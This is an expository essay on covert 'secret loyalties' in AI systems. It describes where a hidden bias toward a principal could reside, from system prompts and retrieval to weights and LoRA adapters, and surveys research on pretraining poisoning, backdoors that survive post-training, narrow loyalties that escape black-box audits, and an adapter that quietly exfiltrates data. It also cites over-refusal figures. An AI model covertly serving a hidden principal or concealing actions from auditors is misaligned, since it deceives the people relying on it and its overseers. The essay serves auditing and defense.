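# Where a covert loyalty can reside in a deployed AI system

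## What is a covert loyalty, and what is a deployed AI system made of?

A covert loyalty is an undisclosed tendency, deliberately installed in an AI system, to serve one actor's interests. Researchers mostly call it a "secret loyalty" and call the actor the principal, who may be a person, a company, a party or a state. The idea draws on computer security, where a trusted program can turn out to contain someone else's code, and on AI alignment research, which studies whether an AI system pursues the goals people intended. It has drawn more attention as officials have come to rely on AI for ordinary work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

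*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives the strict definition, under which a model is secretly loyal if someone has deliberately made it serve one particular actor and has hidden this from operators, auditors and users.

Suppose a ministry is buying road maintenance and has bids from two firms, Alder and Birch. An official gives both bids to the ministry's AI assistant and asks which is better value. Nobody at the ministry knows that someone has arranged for the assistant to favor Alder, which makes Alder the principal.

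Such loyalties differ along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises from the paper by Kwon and colleagues. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty is active. At the narrow end, the attacker fixes a trigger in advance, and at the broad end, the model looks for an opportunity in every situation. Action-space breadth is the freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from a single action the attacker chose beforehand to whatever the model judges useful at the time. An assistant that recommends Alder in one fixed sentence whenever a certain tender number appears is narrow on both. One that adds two points to Alder's score in every comparison has broader activation but only one action. An assistant that is broad on both would look for chances to help Alder in all its work. It might propose technical requirements that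 suit Alder when an official drafts a tender, and leave a complaint about Alder out of the minutes a month later.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses the most concern about the wide forms. It finds some reassurance in the fact that a covert loyalty needs a principal, because auditors can test for loyalty to named candidates. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates worldwide, and that including every insider with access to training infrastructure would add 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones. In the ministry's case, an auditor can swap the names on the two bids and see whether the recommendation follows the name.

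### Overt loyalty, bias and backdoors

Loyalty in an AI system is not inherently wrong. An agent that negotiates for a client should take the client's side, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether 13 frontier models do so when the other party pushes back. An open loyalty can still be dangerous, as when an army of machines obeys one leader, but people can see it and argue about it. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer has written into a model spec, the public document that describes how a model should behave.

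A loyalty is harder to classify when it is only partly disclosed. Suppose an annex to the supplier's contract says that the assistant prefers "partner firms", and lists Alder as one. The ministry's IT department signed the annex, but the official comparing the bids has never seen it. The loyalty is literally overt, because the operator knows about it, but it affects the official and Birch as a secret one would. Banerjee and Aarne observe that human organisations already blur the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty". A more useful test for an audit is whether the people who rely on the assistant's answer could have known about the loyalty.

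A bias that nobody intended also falls outside the definition. Alder may be the older and larger firm, with more friendly text about it on the web, and a model that learned from the web may write about it more warmly. The case is harder if the supplier owns shares in Alder, notices the bias and decides to leave it in place. It seems right to count the bias as a loyalty from then on, because the supplier chose to keep it, even though nobody installed it. Only documents and witnesses could prove what the supplier knew, however. Real cases can be just as hard to classify. When xAI's chatbot Grok consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, xAI called the behavior unintended.

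A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. In the standard case, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the output. With a covert loyalty, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out how to advance it. This requires much more of the model, which has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery. In mixed forms, a password activates the loyalty and the model then chooses how to act on it.

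In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a case that is hard to classify as either a backdoor or a full loyalty. They trained open models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help a particular politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. A fixed-trigger backdoor trained under matched conditions reached about 100% with fewer than 1,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the slower learning of the loyalty to its greater complexity, and place it between a backdoor and a full loyalty. That seems fair, because the model writes a new response for each user but always does the same kind of thing, and nothing in the experiment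 shows it choosing among different ways to help the politician.

One of their comparison models also shows how a deliberate loyalty can look like a mere bias. It favoured politicians other than its intended principal in 19% of the test conversations about them, mostly those with politics similar to the principal's. An auditor who saw only that model might well have attributed the behaviour to a political slant.

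### Why anyone worries about this

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the gravest version of the worry. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. Forethought names three ways this could help a small group: an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A secretly loyal system resembles a human spy inside an institution, except that a whole workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Forethought considers executives of leading AI projects the most likely principals. An executive could order internal AI systems to build the loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, eventually including some that control military equipment.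 All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, and in April 2025 Forethought still thought it very difficult to secretly instil a loyalty in a prominent system. Rigging a tender would do far less harm, but it would not require such advanced AI.

### The model and the system around it

The official's "assistant" is a model with a good deal of software and text around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions often left the boundary between model and system unclear. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and its architecture, which is the plan for combining those parameters. A system would then be the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A recital of the European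 Union's AI Act, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, makes a similar distinction, describing models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

The parameters, also called weights, are numbers, often billions of them, whose values are set during training. In the first and largest stage of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later stages use example answers and ratings. The weights normally stay fixed after training. In a particular conversation, the model relies on its context, which is all the text it reads before it answers. The user may not see most of this text. Banerjee and Aarne contrast models, which learn their behaviour from data, with conventional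 software, whose developers write explicit instructions. An auditor therefore cannot find a loyalty in the weights by reading them like source code.

Much of the rest of the system is easier to read and change. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes filters that work independently of the model, and search sources and tools that engineers can update without retraining the model. Engineers value this because they can repair a system quickly, but it also lets someone alter the assistant's answers without changing the weights.

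### One request, step by step

The official's request, $x$, consists of the question and the text of the two bids. It first passes through an input filter, $F_{\text{in}}$, which checks for forbidden content and may clean or shorten the text. A router, $R$, then chooses a configuration, $k$, which might use a small model for easy questions and a larger one for hard ones. The configuration may also include an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves.

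Next the software assembles the context. The context usually begins with the system prompt, $s$, the standing instructions the developer or the deploying company has written. Memory, $m$, holds notes from earlier conversations. Tool definitions, $t$, describe what each tool does and how the model can call it; the ministry's assistant might have a cost calculator. Retrieved documents, $d$, are the results of a search of the ministry's files or the web, such as past contracts and press reports on the two firms. The filtered request completes the context.

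The model now computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Decoding, $G$, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, the token joins the text, and the computation runs again until the answer is complete. If the model calls a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. An output filter, $F_{\text{out}}$, checks the finished text and may edit or block it, and the official reads the answer, $a$. In symbols:

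$$c = \big(s,\; m,\; t,\; d,\; F_{\text{in}}(x)\big), \qquad k = R\big(F_{\text{in}}(x)\big)$$

$$a = F_{\text{out}}\Big(G\big(f_{\theta_k+\Delta_k},\; c\big)\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the whole context, $f$ is the model's computation as the serving software runs it, $\theta_k$ is the weights of the chosen model, and $\Delta_k$ is the adapter, which is zero if there is none. The order varies in real systems. Some retrieve documents before they route, and some filter at several points, but the answer is still a function of all these parts. Any of them could bias the comparison of the bids.

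| Part | Symbol | One way it could favour Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | $F_{\text{in}}$ | It cuts long documents at a point that removes Birch's list of completed projects. |
| Router | $R$ | It sends tender comparisons to a model that favours Alder and everything else to a neutral one. |
| System prompt | $s$ | A standing instruction gives extra weight to a criterion that only Alder meets. |
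| Memory | $m$ | A saved note says, falsely, that Birch let the ministry down before. |
| Tool definitions | $t$ | The text describing the cost calculator tells the model to leave out a fee that only Alder charges. |
| Retrieved documents | $d$ | The search returns praise of Alder and complaints about Birch. |
| Weights | $\theta_k$ | Training has given the model a preference for Alder. |
| Adapter | $\Delta_k$ | An add-on for procurement work carries the preference, and the base model has none. |
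| Decoding | $G$ | The software raises the score of Alder's name. |
| Output filter | $F_{\text{out}}$ | It deletes a paragraph about Alder's missed deadlines. |

A little arithmetic shows how small a change can matter. In the simplest form of decoding, the probability of a token $v$ is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of $v$ and the sum runs over all possible tokens $w$. Suppose the assistant has written "the stronger bid comes from", only the two firms' names are plausible, each name is one token, and their logits are equal. Each then has a probability of 50%. If Alder's logit rises by 1, its probability becomes $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%, and a rise of 2 makes it about 88%. A sentence in the system prompt could cause that rise, and so could a change to the weights, an adapter, or a line of decoding code. By repeating the question many times an auditor could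 establish that the assistant leans toward Alder, but the answers alone would not show which part was responsible.

A shortened bid or a slanted search instead alters the evidence the model reads. Given that evidence, a fair model would be right to rank Alder first, and inspecting its weights would reveal no covert loyalty.

Different people can influence different terms of the formula. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Someone who controls web pages, PDFs or emails can influence $d$ without an account on the system. A supplier of adapters or fine-tuning data can influence $\Delta_k$ or $\theta_k$, and an attacker in the software supply chain can tamper with the files that describe tools. Insiders and operators may have access to prompts, data stores, model versions and deployment settings,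 which cover most of the remaining terms. Alder would not necessarily need a friend at the AI company, because a friend at the ministry's IT contractor might have enough access.

### A loyalty of the model or of the system?

The strict definition refers to a model, for good reasons. A preference in the weights goes wherever the weights go, and Forethought's scenario, in which one generation of AI passes its loyalty to the next, depends on training. Forethought therefore advises developers to scrutinise models, their training data and the code that trains them. But this usage confuses some people. One reader of *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* asked whether loyalty belonged to post-training adjustments or to "prompt or context manipulation by an app in front of a model".

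The distinction makes little difference to the harm for the ministry, since Birch loses the contract whichever term of the formula has changed, but it matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible and what would fix the problem. Sun and colleagues describe two disputes that depended on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the output. In Italy, the data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over personal data in its training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model. An auditor who examines only one level could blame a sound model or approve a repair that left the weights unchanged.

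The two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues describe, activation and action, also apply to whole systems. An output filter that deletes complaints about Alder performs one fixed action. A system prompt that states a goal and lets a capable model choose how to pursue it can produce a loyalty that is wide in both dimensions, even though nobody has trained the loyalty into the model. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the whole deployed system serves a hidden principal, and to treat the weights as one place where the loyalty may reside.

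This wider use should not cover one-off attacks. Alder writes one of the two bids in $x$, and a bid can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. If this happens in a single tender, the assistant has been attacked, and calling it loyal would stretch the word. But if text from Alder stays in the ministry's document store and sways every later comparison, the system has a standing orientation toward one firm, even if the model has none.

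## Can pretraining data give a model an allegiance?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. If a preference for Alder, the road-building firm in the ministry's tender, enters the weights at this stage, it comes from patterns in what people have written.

### How a repeated association becomes a disposition

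Suppose the training text includes passages that ask who builds better roads. A share $q$ of them go on to name Alder, and the rest name its competitor, Birch. Each passage makes the model a little more likely to predict the name that follows. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to Alder, the average penalty over all these passages is

$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. Training therefore pulls the model toward the proportion in the text, and the gap between the two firms' logits toward

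$$z_{\text{Alder}}-z_{\text{Birch}}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With 50 passages favouring each firm, the gap is zero. If Alder's supporters publish 86 more passages in its favour, the ratio becomes 136 to 50 and the gap is almost exactly 1, which again puts Alder's probability at about 73%.

The formula does not include the rest of the training text, so adding unrelated pages would not change the ratio. Actual training is more complicated, since a model generalises from related sentences and forgets some of its early training data. But the formula suggests why a modest number of documents could change a model's answer to a question that few people write about, but would have little effect on its answer to a widely discussed one.

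*Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of misinformation in continued pretraining, distinguishes targeted misinformation from random noise. Targeted misinformation repeats the same plausible but wrong association, which next-token prediction may amplify. The paper compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have encountered often.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in later training stages, together called post-training, which use far less data. If none of that data concerns road builders, the lean toward Alder may survive and affect the answer to any user who asks about them, even if nothing in the context prompts it.

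### Who can write to the text

Anything a person publishes online may end up in a training set. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, calculated how much pretraining data an attacker could poison through Wikipedia alone. Earlier research had estimated that malicious edits to at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia could reach the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so such edits could supply about 0.27% of the dataset.

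Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 later trained on, and that users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. This did not make the model loyal to anyone, but it shows that one outsider can influence a model's weights by publishing text.

Data suppliers have more control than the people who write web pages, because they decide which pages to keep. Insiders at the developer have even more, because they could add documents after the filters have run or change how often a source appears in training. For example, developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, and whoever sets that weight could increase a page's influence without editing it.

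### The 250-document result

Researchers used to describe the effort an attacker needed as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly assumed 0.1%, which is a billion tokens of poisoned text in a trillion-token dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

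The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents linked a trigger phrase to random text, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text.

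In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter open model and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data. When they continued training on clean text alone, the behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

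Both behaviours are fixed outputs, far simpler than a loyalty, which requires the model to recognise opportunities to act on it. A model that writes gibberish after a phrase has only learned to link the two, and any user who saw the gibberish would know something was wrong. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Lamerton and Roger's work on fine-tuning suggests it does, since their models learned a loyalty to a politician more slowly than they learned a fixed trigger.

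A trigger phrase is also easier for an attacker to exploit than a firm's name. If the phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, the poisoned documents are the only evidence about what follows it. Alder's name already appears in news reports, court records and customers' complaints, which an attacker's documents would have to outweigh. The figure of 250 therefore does not necessarily apply to opinions about a firm or a politician.

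### Implanted preferences, and what survives post-training

The older experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest to the ministry's case. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned for one of four attacks. One attack targeted the model's preferences, using 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. The poisoned documents always took the same side in each comparison, such as ranking HP printers above Epson's or calling the Yangtze longer than the Nile. The attack used no trigger, so the preference could affect anyone who asked.

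The researchers then put the models through two common kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the models questions that had not appeared in training and compared the probabilities each model gave to two prepared answers, one for each side. The poisoned models consistently leaned toward the implanted side, on both products and facts.

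This is good evidence that pretraining text can leave a commercial preference in a finished assistant, though the conditions favoured the attacker. The 0.1% came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, and the models had received only about 5% of OLMo's normal pretraining. Raising the probability of one prepared answer is also a weaker result than getting the model to make a recommendation in a long comparison of bids, and the test did not require the model to look for opportunities to act on the preference.

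Two of the other attacks also survived post-training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and it worked even when 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The other made the model reveal its prompt. The fourth attack, which used a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did. It tracked backdoors in agents through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, again with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned. It tried two designs for the poisoned documents. One produced a backdoor that lasted into the finished agent at both 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the other left a much weaker one. The backdoor hardly showed right after pretraining, because the model had not yet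 learned the chat format, but it emerged during SFT. DPO then made almost no difference, and reinforcement learning sometimes weakened it slightly. An auditor who tested only the freshly pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor. Capability tests would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned models did as well as clean ones at every stage.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In its experiments, a round of clean DPO disabled a backdoor planted during SFT in models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, that backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and the clean DPO used harmlessness data, so the later training directly addressed the planted behaviour. The same may be true of the attack that failed for Zhang and colleagues. A plausible reading of all three papers is that post-training tends to overwrite behaviour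 that its own examples cover and to leave other behaviour unchanged. On that reading, a planted preference between two road builders would be more likely to survive than a planted willingness to answer dangerous requests, because developers train assistants at length to refuse such requests but have little reason to train them on the merits of the two builders.

### State media in the training text

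The experiments so far deliberately poisoned the training data of fairly small models. Governments have been filling the web with their own wording for years, aiming it at human readers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this text has affected commercial chatbots.

The researchers first compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. To test whether commercial models had been trained on such text, the researchers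 gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word.

To test cause and effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate versions on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, and general Chinese web text. Every version then received the same English instruction training and answered political questions about China. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than those of the version without extra pretraining almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version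 trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

Only this study, of the six in the paper, can separate the effect of pretraining from that of later layers, because the versions of the model differed only in the extra text. It still only imitates commercial pretraining. The researchers trained the model on the state's text last, and models tend to retain recent text better. To save computing power, they also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

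The remaining studies tested commercial models from the outside. In one, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants judged which answer was more favourable to China without knowing which was which. They picked the Chinese-language answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other matters. Several models gave similar results on questions from real users. Another comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In those with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English.

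These audits cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. Less post-training in some languages, or different filters for them, might produce the same gap. Waight and colleagues grant that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that training data best explains all six together. That does seem the most likely explanation, but applying the Llama result to the commercial models is still an inference.

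The slant is also not a covert loyalty, because nobody seems to have installed it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots' output. But someone who wanted to install a loyalty could use the same route. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. A large firm with a busy press office in a small country might meet all these conditions.

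Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. But given the results by language, an evaluation in English could miss much of a slant that is strongest in Chinese.

### Chatbots that will not criticise restrictive leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), a study of ten commercial models from six companies, found a different pattern. The Board, a body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked each model seven questions about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom, have no such laws or do not enforce them. The Board repeated each question five times and collected 13,524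 answers.

Two of the questions asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones, but the results varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, and Grok 4 Fast never refused.

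The design rules out a chat product's hidden instructions and the cloud services' optional content filters as causes of the difference. The Oversight Board reached the models through cloud services, switched off those filters, and gave every model the same short system prompt. The difference could still come from pretraining, post-training or a restriction the companies built in elsewhere, and the Board states that it cannot determine the cause. Some refusals mentioned laws against insulting the monarch, but a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it refused. Post-training seems the more likely source because developers usually train models to refuse at that stage, though the models may have picked up the idea that criticising certain rulers is dangerous from pretraining text.

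The results also don't look much like allegiance. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They advised against protesting more often in the restrictive places, but they commonly cited safety and legal risk and seldom praised the rulers. A model loyal to the Thai king would presumably praise him. Auditors who count refusals could therefore confuse excessive caution with a hidden loyalty, since both could produce the same number.

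### How much could an outsider achieve?

There is a reasonable case that outsiders could not install a loyalty through pretraining. Someone who publishes pages for a crawler to find does not know which ones the developer will collect, how many the filters will remove, or how post-training will change the effect of the rest. They cannot see the results until the next model is released, perhaps months later, and a failed attempt offers little guidance for a second.

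Souly and colleagues' work weakens part of this argument. If an attack needs only a few hundred documents, an attacker who plants a few thousand would still have enough left after a filter removes nine in ten. Bigger datasets also offer more places to plant text without raising the number of documents needed. Filters are likely to be worst at catching the documents that matter most here, which are those that express a preference. Zhang and colleagues expect a check for unnatural text to catch some gibberish, but think preference documents would get past most filters because they are written in ordinary English.

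A more serious obstacle for an outsider is the lack of feedback, which remains even if only a few documents are needed. An outsider might manage to instill a fixed response to a rare phrase, or a bias on a subject that few people discuss. Getting a model to pursue someone's interests with judgement would probably take trial and error. No published experiment has produced such a loyalty through pretraining text alone. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can inspect the filters and test partly trained models. People inside the developer are therefore the greater concern during pretraining, even though anyone can publish text that may end up in the training data.

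### What data records and data audits can detect

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes three defensive positions. The strongest includes a tamper-proof record of all the data used in training. The middle position lacks that record but still prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. The weakest relies on audits of the trained model alone, and in January 2026 the author suspected that the leading companies were in this position. The author expects the middle position to prove inadequate eventually.

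A record of this kind can expose documents that entered training without a known source, or that someone altered after filtering, so it is most useful against insiders. It does little about a web page collected in the normal way, since the page's recorded source would be correct.

An auditor has to read the data to find such pages, and reading a random sample would be impractical. If the other documents in the largest model's training set were about as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain roughly 155 million documents. An auditor would have to read about 1.9 million of them at random to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned ones.

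Searching for a particular suspect is much more practical. An auditor who wonders about Alder can pull out every passage that mentions it, count how many praise it, and check whether they share wording or came from a handful of sites. Waight and colleagues did this for the Chinese state by matching strings of five words, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, could support the same comparison for many other governments. Blocking official websites would miss most of this text, because other sites had copied the wording. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from a known government or news domain. A search by name can also miss relevant data, because experiments on subliminal learning have passed traits between models through data that never mentions those traits.

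Even a thorough search of the pretraining data cannot establish intent, because a hundred favourable articles about Alder may come from a paid campaign or from satisfied towns. The search can still help locate a loyalty. If the ministry's assistant still favours Alder when the names on the bids are swapped, and the pretraining text treats the two firms alike, the auditor has reason to look next at fine-tuning, the system prompt and the other parts of the system.

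The largest gap in the evidence on pretraining itself is which backdoors survive in models of commercial size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several known rates, and check which remain at the end.

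## Can fine-tuning or a removable adapter carry a loyalty?

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, usually to prepare it for a particular job. A contractor might fine-tune a general model on old tenders so that it writes evaluations in the ministry's format. The contractor can choose the examples, test the result the same day, and try again if it fails. An outsider who plants text for pretraining can do none of this, so a contractor would find it much easier to make the assistant favour Alder.

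Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. Many people who customise open models use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces a small add-on file called an adapter.

### How an adapter changes a model

A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the standard formula:

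$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a number the trainer picks to set the strength of the change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter needs only

$$4096\times16+16\times4096=131{,}072$$

numbers for that matrix, or less than 0.8% as many.

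When a list of values $h$ reaches the matrix, the model computes

$$W'h = Wh+\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ah)$$

$A$ reduces the 4,096 values to 16, and $B$ expands them again. The adapter can therefore change the output along only 16 directions, but a preference may need very few. Nief and colleagues found that, in adapters with a rank below 64, a single direction reproduced most of a trait such as a fondness for cats.

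The operator can merge the adapter by adding $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ once and saving the result. The merged model is the same size as the base model, and its file need not contain any record of the adapter. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the merged model. Apart from rounding errors, the difference for each matrix will have rank at most 16, which suggests that someone merged an adapter.

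The operator can also keep the adapter separate from the base model. The serving software then loads the base model once, holds many adapters in memory, and applies the one needed for each request. One machine can serve dozens of customised models this way. The ministry's procurement office might get one adapter while its press office gets another.

An audit of the base model alone could then miss the loyalty. The file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, might match that of the public release, and the base model might give even-handed answers in every test, while the procurement office received answers from a model that favoured Alder. To rule this out, the auditor needs the adapter files and a record of which adapter the software applied to each request.

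Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) uses the serving program vLLM to reproduce originsec's demonstration of an adapter that makes a model pass on data through a tool. The model writes the user a normal reply that never mentions the transfer. In this demonstration, the data was invented and the tool only wrote to a local file.

### A loyalty that outside audits missed

Lamerton and Roger also used adapters to make models loyal to a politician. They applied them to versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty appeared at a rate of about 70% at all three sizes. On ordinary chats, the loyal models' predictions hardly differed from those of the base models.

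Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their text output. They asked direct questions, wrote the beginning of the model's answer or private reasoning, dropped the chat format, and let the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge, and checked every apparent detection by hand.

| What the auditor knew beforehand | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
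|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the principal's name | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

The best result, 17% (five answers out of 30), came from direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. Knowing the activating condition without the name did not help. These results do not necessarily show that the models concealed the loyalty well, because it appears in a narrow set of conversations. When Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an automated auditing agent, its conversations did not trigger the behaviour at the three lower levels of knowledge either.

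An auditor who knows both the principal and the condition still needs a comparison. Given both, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models, but the smallest base model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Swapping the principal's name for another politician's was more informative. In a separate test with the other techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for its real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians.

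This supports testing for loyalty to named candidates, but the work grows quickly when the condition is unknown. With 25 candidates, 40 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations for one model. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

Reading the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary chats at 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. Loyalty examples made up five of the seven conversations given the highest rating in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. A sample of 100 from the last mixture would contain about three loyalty examples, so Haiku probably missed most of them,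 though one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. The task was fairly easy, because the examples encouraged users toward violence and sabotage. Friendly remarks about a road builder would be much harder to notice, and a contractor might not hand over the data.

The experiment tested one narrow behaviour in models that are small and old by late-2026 standards. The loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. A better-funded attacker might do better. Most importantly, the auditors had no access to the models' internals. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably need to monitor training data and look inside the model as well.

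*LoyalLens*, a small project by 2vane, offers some early evidence that inspecting a model's internals can help detect a loyalty. 2vane trained a loyal model and a neutral one on data that differed by only about 120 tokens of answers. A simple classifier could then tell the two apart perfectly from their internal activations, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. But a real auditor would rarely have such a closely matched neutral model, and the classifier did not transfer from one principal to another.

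Audits can succeed when a model does not hide what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

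Monitoring the training data works only if the loyalty is visible there. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that shows no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

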